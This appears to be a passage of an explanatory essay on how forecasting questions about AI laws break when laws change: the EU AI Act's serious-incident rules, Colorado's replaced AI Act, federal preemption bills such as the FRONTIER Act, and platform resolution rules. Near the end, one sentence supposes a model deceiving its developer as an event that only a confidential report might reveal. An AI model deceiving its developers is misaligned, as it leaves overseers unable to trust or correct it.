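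The forecast for the first question should have changed several times while the question was open. Before November 2025, a forecaster could mostly rely on the date in the act. After the proposal, the answer depended on whether the EU could pass a delay in eight and a half months. When the April talks failed, all three institutions wanted a delay, but the original date would take effect automatically if they didn't agree in time. Suppose a forecaster then estimated a 90% chance of a deal by mid-May and, given a deal, a 90% chance of publication before August 2. The chance of a delay in time would be 81%, leaving 19% for Yes. After the May 7 deal, only the chance of timely publication mattered, so the probability of Yes would fall to 10%.

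### How many serious incidents will companies report in 2027?

In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date from which Article 73 would apply. A question writer who read this would naturally have chosen 2027 for a question, as the first full calendar year of reporting. After the omnibus, the reporting duty has practical effect in 2027 only from December 2, and only for stand-alone systems.

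Suppose a forecaster had expected 120 Article 73 reports about stand-alone systems in a full year. The remaining 30 days are about 8% of the year, so simple scaling gives ten. That is probably still too many. Systems already on the market are exempt until their providers significantly change them, so in December the duty will cover only new and recently redesigned systems. Providers also generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, with shorter limits for deaths and the worst disruptions of infrastructure. A provider that learns of an injury on December 20 can report it on time in January 2028. A forecast of zero to three would be more sensible, even with no change in how often AI hurts people.

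But if a question counts reports "under the AI Act", reports on general-purpose models under Article 55 also count, for the whole year, so a forecaster who reads that the act was delayed and answers "zero" could make the opposite mistake. The Article 55 duty will cover more models in 2027, because providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the act. If the question counts reports "under Article 73", Article 55 reports don't count, and OpenAI's 2026 disclosure would not help forecast the number.

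The number of incident reports may be harder to find than to forecast. Article 73 sends reports to the authorities of the country where the incident happened, and those authorities must notify the Commission. For systems that the AI Office supervises, providers instead report to the AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and the office passes the information on to the country where the provider is based. Adding the national totals to the AI Office's total could therefore count the same incident twice. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to publish a total. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations by the providers it supervises, including any penalties, so a question about those decisions would be much easier to resolve.

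Accidents involving industrial machines may drop out of a count of reports under the AI Act. The omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. According to the recitals, these requirements should reflect provisions including Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents. If an AI-controlled press crushes a worker's hand in 2029, the manufacturer may therefore have to report it under the Machinery Regulation. That report would count toward a question about reports "under EU law", but not one about reports under the AI Act.

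### Does an event meet the definition of a serious incident?

The third question borrows only the act's words: "Before 2028, will an event occur that meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident?" Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
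- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The act's definition of a "serious incident" has applied since February 2, 2025, along with the rest of its first chapter. The only existing definition in Article 3 that the omnibus changed is "safety component", though it also added two definitions of company sizes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every deletion and addition in the full text. A fixed reference to the original act and a live reference to the current one therefore give the same test for a serious incident.

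The definition also doesn't depend on the high-risk rules, because it covers any "AI system". A system that will never be high-risk can cause a serious incident that nobody has to report under Article 73. The grid attack from the earlier examples meets the definition as soon as one person dies. It would probably not qualify under the second item if engineers restored the grid, because that item requires the disruption to be irreversible.

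Under the EU's definition, a single death or serious injury can be a serious incident, even if the AI contributed only indirectly. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set the threshold at more than 50. If a driver-assistance system misreads a road and a passenger dies, that probably meets the EU's definition. A forecaster should therefore give the third question a probability close to 100%, though someone who sees "serious incident" next to questions about catastrophes could easily answer 5%.

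The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case, since nobody died. A question about it would depend on whether the damage to the company's systems was serious harm to property, or whether the break-in fits another item in the definition. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 could make such cases easier, since it will cover what counts as a serious incident and how directly the AI must have caused it. The guidance was originally due in August 2025, but the Commission still hadn't published the final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It formally concerns high-risk systems, but people resolving questions about other systems would probably rely on it too, so it could change their answers even if the definition stays the same.

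### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by the use of an AI system.

Colorado's act, like the EU's, uses the term "high-risk", but defines it differently. In Colorado's 2024 text, a system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one that significantly affects whether or on what terms someone gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or an essential government service. Software that screens job applicants can be high-risk under both definitions, but software that keeps a power grid stable can be high-risk only under the EU's, because it makes no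 consequential decisions about people.

The two laws also cover different incidents. The attack on the power grid is a serious incident under the EU act, but it isn't algorithmic discrimination. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects older applicants, that is algorithmic discrimination under Colorado's 2024 text, and it may also be a serious incident in the EU because it breaches rules that protect fundamental rights. Anyone writing a question about "an incident involving high-risk AI" therefore has to name the law they mean.

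The duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. In August 2025, legislators in a special session moved the date to June 30, 2026. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, and the US Justice Department challenged the law in court. On May 14, 2026, 47 days before the new date, Polis signed a replacement.

Whether "Colorado's AI Act" ever took effect depends on what the question's writer meant by the name and by "took effect". The 2024 act became law, unlike SB 1047, so "Will Colorado enact an AI Act in 2024?" resolves Yes. "Will companies have to comply with it by February 1, 2026?" resolves No because of the first postponement. On May 14 the 2024 act still hadn't bound anyone. It could have done so later only if the replacement had left the old duties in place past June 30. New York's late amendments apparently left old duties in place for eight days. Whether Colorado's 2024 act ever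 bound anyone therefore depends on when its repeal took effect, which may not be the date the repeal was signed.

A question that stays open longer, such as "Will Colorado's AI Act take effect before 2028?", may become ambiguous if journalists and lawyers keep using the act's nickname for its replacement. If the question gives the 2024 bill's number, SB 24-205, a replacement with another number shouldn't count. If it gives only the nickname, there is a reasonable case for counting the replacement, because the writer probably wanted to know whether Colorado would regulate AI. Two forecasters who both understand the law could therefore give very different answers, one 5% because the 2024 act won't take effect and the other 90% because its replacement probably will.

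Replacing a law also causes more problems for questions that borrow its definitions than the EU's amendments did. A live reference to "algorithmic discrimination", like one to "critical harm" in New York, works only if the new law defines the same term or one that clearly takes its place. Nobody has to make that judgment about the EU's definition of a serious incident, because the term stayed in the same article of the same act.

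Questions that relied on the 2024 act's notices have lost their data source. The act would have required a deployer to notify Colorado's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination. The answer to "How many such notices will the attorney general receive under SB 24-205 in the first half of 2026?" is zero because the duty couldn't begin before June 30. It would have been zero no matter how much Colorado's hiring and lending systems discriminated.

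The lawsuits raise a similar problem. Filing a suit doesn't change a law's wording or dates, but a court order can suspend enforcement, and a final judgment can strike the law down. If the legislature replaces the law first, the judges may have nothing left to decide. If a question asked "Will a court strike down Colorado's 2024 AI Act by 2028?", a No could mean that judges found the act constitutional or that the legislature repealed it before they ruled. Forecasters who thought the legal case against the act was strong might have been right and still lost points. To find out what judges thought of the arguments, a question writer would need to ask about a ruling on the merits and annul the question if the court never makes one.

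## Federal preemption of state AI laws

California, New York and Colorado changed their own AI laws. Congress could also override those laws without a vote in any state legislature, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme when it conflicts with state law. Federal politicians and officials made at least eight attempts or proposals to override state AI laws between May 2025 and November 2026. None had displaced a state law by the end of that month.

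### Express, conflict and field preemption

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find that Congress displaced a state law without saying so. They find conflict preemption if nobody can obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. They find field preemption if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left the states no room to regulate it, and then even a state law that agrees with the federal one is preempted.

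Suppose Congress orders developers to keep any theft of model weights secret for 30 days while the FBI investigates. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a developer whose stolen model injures someone can't obey both laws. The federal law would override California's deadline for such thefts but leave the rest of SB 53 in force. If Congress instead created a licensing agency for frontier models and didn't mention the states, a developer might argue that federal law preempted all of SB 53. The ruling on that argument would be harder to forecast, because a judge would have to infer from the size of the federal scheme what Congress meant to leave to the states.

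A headline about "federal AI preemption" could describe a statute that sets a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. For example, New York normally requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, and California requires it within 15 days. If a federal law set a seven-day deadline as a ceiling, developers everywhere would have seven days. If the deadline were a floor, New York could keep its 72 hours, but a developer in California that waited until the fifteenth day would break federal law.

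### What is left of a preempted law

Congress or a court can stop California from enforcing SB 53, but only California can repeal it. Several states' abortion bans stayed in their codes for decades after *Roe v. Wade* made them unenforceable in 1973, and some of those states tried to enforce them again after the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. Those bans conflicted with the Constitution rather than a federal statute, but a preempted law also stays in the state's code.

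People can usually still read a preempted law's definitions after reporting and enforcement under it have stopped. Suppose Congress displaces SB 53's duties in 2027, and the attack on the power grid from the earlier examples kills 70 people in 2028. Anyone can still look up the definition of catastrophic risk in California's code and confirm that 70 deaths exceed its threshold of 50. A question that borrows only that definition can resolve Yes, whether its reference to the law is fixed or live. A question about whether the developer will report the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services will probably resolve No, since the developer no longer has to. People could disagree about whether SB 53 is still "in effect", because it remains in the code but its main duties bind nobody.

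SB 53 provides that it won't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, according to the background to Manifold's question on the subject. Preemption would be a weak reason to treat SB 53's definition as no longer applying in a forecasting question, because the question uses only the definition's wording and doesn't depend on California applying it.

### Eight attempts without a statute

| Date | Attempt | What it is | What it would do to state laws |
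| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | A provision that the House passed and the Senate removed | Block state AI laws for ten years |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | An instruction to federal officials | Challenge them in court and withhold some federal money |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework | A request to Congress | Replace them with a national standard |
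| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act | A draft for discussion in the House | Displace laws on AI development for three years |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | A proposed statement of the agency's views | Treat some of them as already preempted |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A House bill | Displace rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | A bill with no published text | Override state AI laws, to an unknown extent |
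| November 19, 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | A summary of a bill | Displace only laws weaker than the federal one |

The 2025 moratorium was the only one to pass a chamber of Congress, the House. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and the bill became law without it three days later. A forecaster who took the House vote to mean that the moratorium would probably become law would have been badly wrong.

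An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Executive Order 14365 had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband program. The Commerce Department was due to refer such laws to the task force by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

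Federal pressure can change state law even without legal force. A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, died in the state's Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A forecaster who considered only the president's legal powers might have overestimated the bill's chances. But the pressure failed elsewhere. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the tech industry had asked for a veto.

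### Lawsuits and the FTC

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department claimed the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* adds that the department separately challenged the act's exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity. Neither is a preemption argument, so if the department had won on those grounds, "Will a court find a state AI law preempted in 2026?" should still have resolved No, though many news readers would have expected a Yes.

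Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on the lawsuit. While the case was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided whether to block it. Because such an agreement protects only one company, a question about whether Colorado would "suspend" its law could have become ambiguous even without a court ruling.

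xAI also sued Minnesota, over a ban on software that makes realistic nude images of people. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. This is a real ruling on a state AI law, but it came in a free speech case, so it is almost no evidence of how judges will rule on preemption.

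The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The objection is strong because a policy statement only announces how the agency understands existing law, and judges can disagree, whereas a federal regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to write it. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the FTC's theory, or in a task force case, as something to watch for.

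### From a broad override to a floor

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on using or deploying one, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft does not distinguish between "federalized" and "preempted".

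The override's three-year limit matters for long-range questions. If the draft had become law in January 2027 and Congress hadn't renewed the override, California could probably have resumed enforcing SB 53 in January 2030 without passing it again. A question about the state's incident reports in 2031 might then have had an answer, although the same question about 2028 would not have.

The reach of the draft depended on the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing federal statute uses this phrase to preempt state laws, so courts have no precedent for it. He contrasts it with "relating to", which displaces any state law connected with the subject, and "expressly regulates", used in the federal law on spam email, which displaces only state laws whose text names the subject. Bullock expected courts to read the draft's phrase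 as narrower than the first but broader than the second, and to look at what a state law does rather than what it is called.

He based this partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses and was therefore preempted. A state law on chatbots for children could be preempted for the same reason. It might apply only to companies that operate chatbots, but if those companies can comply only by retraining their models, the law regulates development in practice.

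On this reading, the draft would have preempted far more than three frontier laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly have covered Texas's AI law, the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. He was less sure about the laws on children's chatbots.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. Section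 9 has no expiry date.

The word "new" could cause a dispute over which state laws the clause preempts. SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026, so California might argue that they aren't new and that Congress only meant to stop states from adding more. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets closely related state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A judge might give the summary some weight, but Congress would be voting only on the bill. Replacing "new" with "any" would remove the ambiguity.

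Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. But the federal reports would cover different events. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or gets hurt, while the FRONTIER Act counts any unauthorized access to the weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. If there were ten weight thefts in a year and one led to an injury, California would count one and the federal government ten. A question that accepts "reports under SB 53 or a federal successor" would therefore show a tenfold jump when the federal law replaced SB 53, even if developers had become no worse at protecting their models.

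Some incidents would fall under no reporting requirement. The bill's reporting duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Section 9 would preempt state reporting requirements for incidents involving any AI model, even though its headings mention "frontier AI". If a developer lost control of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the federal law wouldn't require a report and no state could. California might also have to stop requiring safety frameworks before the federal requirement began, because the bill would give large developers at least a year to publish theirs but sets no later start date for Section 9.

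The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's and has the same casualty and damage thresholds, so the grid attack would meet both definitions. The bill's item on weapons also covers cyber weapons, and it requires help that isn't publicly available instead of expert-level help. Moving a question from SB 53's definition to the federal one would therefore change little for the grid attack but might change a lot for an attack with a pathogen.

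LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Meanwhile, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Since nobody had published the text, a forecaster couldn't tell whether the override would apply to SB 53's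 reporting duty.

On November 19, Trahan changed her approach and proposed making the FRONTIER Act a floor, which would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her revisions also add near misses to the incidents that must be reported, which would further raise a federal count even if harm did not increase. She published only a summary, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

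Democrats take control of the House when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then dies, and a reintroduced bill gets a new number. So "Will H.R. 9925 become law?" is almost certain to resolve No within weeks, while "Will the FRONTIER Act become law by 2029?" could still resolve Yes.

### National uniformity and state authority

Industry's case for a single set of rules is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.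 Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate is poor evidence for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, because it covers preempting state AI laws in general, while the bill targets a few frontier AI laws with nearly the same transparency rules.

Bullock has a better argument for federal law, although he opposed the June draft. He argues that states have too few experts and too little power to write detailed rules for frontier developers. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a vague document, and he thinks xAI did. Illinois requires outside audits, but the companies hire and pay the auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards. These points support federal duties, but they don't show that Congress should also forbid states to go further.

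The case for preempting state laws, rather than only setting a federal minimum, depends on the burden of conflicting state rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises a uniform standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations". A federal minimum wouldn't prevent this, because each state could add its own requirements. But so far New York and Illinois have mostly copied California's transparency rules, so the patchwork is still only a predicted burden for frontier developers.

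Opponents also predict that preemption would keep states from strengthening their laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock similarly worried less about the laws the draft would displace than about those it would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI gets more dangerous. He argued that states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so a federal law that looked adequate in 2026 might stay in place long after it stopped being adequate. Three states have enacted frontier safety laws and Congress has enacted none, which supports his first point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects to the July bill's preemption and to its lack of any way for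 whistleblowers to report violations.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. His objection applies to the executive order and probably to the FTC's statement, but not to an act of Congress. A forecaster who accepts it would put a low probability on an order or an agency displacing SB 53, but wouldn't change the probability that Congress does so by statute.

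### Will federal law preempt SB 53 by November 2028?

Manifold's question on federal preemption resolves Yes only if a federal statute is enacted and in effect, regulates the safety, transparency or incident reporting of AI models, and thereby supersedes or preempts "major provisions" of SB 53. Executive orders, agency rules and court decisions don't count, and funding conditions count only if they come with express preemption.

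| Event before the deadline | Resolution under the written criteria |
| --- | --- |
| The FRONTIER Act becomes law as introduced | Probably Yes |
| Congress bans state AI laws and adds no federal rules | Unclear |
| Congress lets the Commerce Department displace state laws, and the department displaces SB 53 | Unclear |
| The FTC adopts its policy statement | No |
| A court strikes down SB 53 in a case brought by the task force | No |
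| California repeals SB 53 to keep federal broadband money | No |

It is unclear whether a bare ban on state AI laws would count, because the statute has to regulate AI models and a ban like the 2025 moratorium would regulate only the states. The question's writer discusses that moratorium in the background section as an earlier attempt at preemption, so they would probably count a new one. It would also be unclear whether the question covers the Commerce Department displacing SB 53 under a power from Congress, because an agency rule doesn't count but this one would get its force from a statute.

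In an April 2026 copy of the page, the price was 50%, with one trader and a total volume of 50 units of play money. The trader had bought No because the description then gave December 31, 2026 as the deadline. The question's writer replied that this was a mistake in AI-generated text and offered a refund, and the trader sold without a loss. There was no statute in early December 2026, so the mistaken deadline would have made No nearly certain, while the real one leaves the next Congress almost its whole term to act. The 50% price is worthless as evidence because the only trader had sold. The title gives the deadline only as "Nov 2028", although the criteria depend on the exact day.

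The question's criteria identify SB 53 by session, subject and signature date because California's legislature reuses bill numbers in each two-year session. The SB 53 of 2023–24, on storing firearms, also became law. A new session opens on December 7, 2026 and will presumably produce another SB 53, so a 2027 headline about senators gutting SB 53 could refer to an unrelated bill.

*Partial preemption.* The question's background lists safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections as the main contents of SB 53. Section 9(b) covers the first two but doesn't mention whistleblowers, so those protections would probably survive. The criteria require only the loss of "major provisions", so Yes is the natural answer unless California's argument about the word "new" succeeds. A narrower statute that displaced only incident reporting would be harder to resolve. Reporting is surely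 a major provision, but a trader holding No would point out that the criteria use the plural.

If the federal law sets a floor, the answer depends on whether SB 53 is more protective, and it may be more protective in some ways and less in others. The July bill requires yearly outside audits of large developers, and SB 53 doesn't. But the July bill counts a developer as large only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while SB 53's threshold is annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with $700 million in annual revenue that had spent $400 million on AI would have to publish a framework only under SB 53. If a court compared the two laws as wholes, it might find California's weaker and set all of it aside, which would resolve the question Yes. If it compared them provision by provision, much of SB 53 could stand. Until Trahan publishes the full text, a forecaster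 should treat the passage of a ceiling as close to a Yes and the passage of a floor as closer to 50%.

An injunction against SB 53 itself wouldn't affect the question, because court decisions don't count. The question would still resolve No even if California couldn't enforce any of the law. An injunction against the federal statute would lead to a No only if the statute is "stayed nationwide as of the deadline". In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court sharply limited judges' power to block a federal policy for people who aren't part of the lawsuit. California would be the obvious plaintiff, so it might win an order that protects only California. The question would then literally resolve Yes, even though California could fully enforce SB 53.

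The stay clause also makes early resolution risky. Suppose a preempting statute takes effect in March 2027 and someone resolves the question Yes that week. If a court stays the statute nationwide in June 2028 and the stay lasts past the deadline, the question should have been resolved No.

The question resolves No if California first repeals or "materially" alters SB 53, and this rule could matter sooner than any lawsuit. The criteria don't define a material change, though halving the casualty threshold would surely qualify and correcting a typo surely wouldn't. The state's yearly reviews could lead it to raise the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, which would exempt many models and probably count as material. If that change took effect on January 1, 2028, and Congress displaced all of SB 53 that March, the question would resolve No as long as the change was material, even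 though federal law had preempted SB 53 eight months before the deadline.

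## Writing questions that survive legal change

Manifold's question about the preemption of SB 53 has to follow the law closely because it is about what will happen to the law. A question about people killed or injured by AI doesn't need to, but its writer still has to decide how to use the statute. The main options are to copy the statute's definition, cite the law as amended, or copy the definition and name a successor. Suppose a question opened in January 2026, runs to the end of 2028, and uses SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

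### Copying, citing and naming a successor

If the writer copies the definition into the question and gives the version's date, the same test applies for all three years. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the act as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, dated September 29, 2025. That chapter citation is a better label than "SB 53" because California reuses bill numbers.

The writer should copy from the statute, not from a summary. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a risk that a developer's use of a model could cause the deaths. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also covers developing, storing and deploying a model, and requires only that this "materially contribute" to the deaths. If thieves copied a model from a badly guarded server and used it to kill 60 people, the word "storage", which the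 summary omits, could matter.

A fixed copy of a law's text fails if the text was poorly written or depends on something the question writer left out. SB 53, for example, doesn't define "serious injury", so an exact copy doesn't either. The question writer has to make most of the judgments, by finding such gaps before anyone forecasts. The resolver then mainly has to judge facts.

A live reference, such as "as SB 53, with any amendments, defines it on the day of the incident", ties the question to California's definition at the time of the event. The reference fails if the legislature repeals the definition or drops the term. Forecasters also have to predict what legislators will do, and whoever resolves the question has to find the right text and decide whether a renamed term is still the same one.

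The writer can also copy the law's text into the question and define a successor that takes over if the legislature replaces the law. In some contracts on legislation, Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange where people bet real money, identifies a law by a list of essential characteristics, whatever its number, title or sponsor. A law with extra provisions still counts, but one that lacks a listed characteristic doesn't. A writer could similarly accept "any California or federal statute that requires developers of frontier models to report incidents and sets a threshold of deaths or injuries" as the successor to SB 53. The question would then use SB 53's test until the replacement and the successor's test afterwards.

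This design fails if two laws qualify, such as a federal statute and a new Californian one, and the writer hasn't ranked them. It can also produce different thresholds for the same policy change, depending on how legislators draft it. If California raised the threshold from 50 to 100 by editing the number in the existing section, that would be an amendment, and the question would keep the threshold of 50. If it repealed the whole chapter and inserted a new one, as New York did with the RAISE Act, that would arguably be a replacement, and the question would move to 100. The person resolving the question would have to decide whether the law had been amended or replaced.

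Successor clauses work better for sources than for definitions. A question that names "the Office of Emergency Services, or any agency that takes over its job" as its source will still have one if the job moves to another agency, and the clause doesn't change which incidents count.

### Should the definition follow the regulator?

The best argument for live references is that official evidence follows the current law. If the legislature later limited SB 53's reporting duty to incidents with more than 100 victims, the state's figures would leave out an incident with 70, and a question using the old threshold would lose its official source. A live reference also picks up corrections, such as the fix to SB 1047's drafting mistake.

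A question about harm doesn't have to use the regulator's threshold. If 70 people die in a blackout, coroners, investigators and journalists will record the deaths regardless of what the developer has to file. Legislators may also have raised the threshold for a reason unrelated to harm, such as reducing paperwork.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* suggests a way to choose. A question that uses a proxy is misaligned only to the extent that the proxy diverges from what the question's writer cares about. A fixed number is the closer proxy if the writer cares about deaths, while the current definition is closer if the writer wants to know how busy California's regulators will be.

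The reply is convincing for mass deaths, which are hard to hide, but weaker for an event like a model deceiving its developer, where a confidential report may be the only evidence. A question about such an event may have to use the regulator's current categories, because otherwise nobody could resolve it.

### Platform rules

Even a careful question can end up without an answer, and platforms handle this differently. Polymarket settles most disputes through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. They can vote "Unknown / 50-50", according to *What is UMA* in Polymarket Guide, an unofficial handbook. The table compares this with the other platforms' published rules. The Kalshi rules come from a January 2025 rulebook that the exchange has since amended.

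| | If there is no answer | Changes after opening | Title and fine print |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | "Ambiguous" or "Annulled", with no scores | Administrators may clarify, depending mainly on fairness to forecasters | The written criteria decide, and the title should match them |
| Manifold | N/A, with stakes returned | Mostly up to the question's creator | The description may explain an obscure title |
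| Polymarket | A 50-50 split, if voters choose it | "Additional context", which can't change the question's fundamental intent | The rules decide |
| Kalshi | The last traded price, or a split that a committee considers fair | A new source or new dates; explanatory notes if Kalshi wishes | The full rules decide |

These differences affect how much traders get back. Suppose someone buys a Yes share for 30 cents, legislators then replace the cited law, the price falls to 10 cents, and nobody can say what the question now means. Annulment on Manifold returns the 30 cents, in play money, so the trader breaks even. A 50-50 result on Polymarket pays 50 cents, a gain of 20 cents. Kalshi may pay the last traded price of 10 cents, a loss of 20 cents.

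DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi settled a contract at the last traded price before the death of the person it was about, then proposed adding this method to its rulebook in March 2026.

The platforms can also interpret the same event differently. When Cardi B danced during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show without audibly singing, Polymarket counted it as a performance, while Kalshi effectively gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* puts the volume of Kalshi's market at more than $47.3 million. Platforms could disagree in the same way about whether an AI law is "in effect".

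Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question that hasn't been open long, has contradictory criteria, or needs a detail that doesn't substantially change its meaning. Manifold gives creators more freedom, and its moderators let a creator's resolution stand if it is even weakly defensible. If the criteria are unclear and the creator can't be persuaded to resolve the question, three moderators must all agree on a reading. Otherwise, they resolve it N/A.

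Kalshi may post notes about how it interprets its rules but doesn't have to, according to its *Additional Details*. It has also amended contracts it had already certified, using an emergency filing during the government shutdown in October 2025.

A contract's title can be much broader than its criteria. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* describes a contract whose criteria required a law regulating large language models, for example by limiting how developers train them. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Many people would call that AI regulation, but a note about the act was added to the contract's page, and the contract went on trading at 1 cent.

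A writer can prevent some of this by putting the decisive condition in the title. Polymarket ran a question on whether South Korea's Yoon would be in jail before September, but its rules required only an arrest or detention. Polymarket Guide's *Rule Pitfalls* reports that the title was later changed from "in jail" to "arrested", while the rules stayed the same.

Adding fine print also has a drawback, because fewer people read it. One reader of a post about a forecasting contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked where to find the criteria and gave estimates from about 80% to 5% depending on what they were. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* described a Kalshi market whose fine print cost many traders real money, and warned that few people would write questions if every platform required as much precision as Metaculus.

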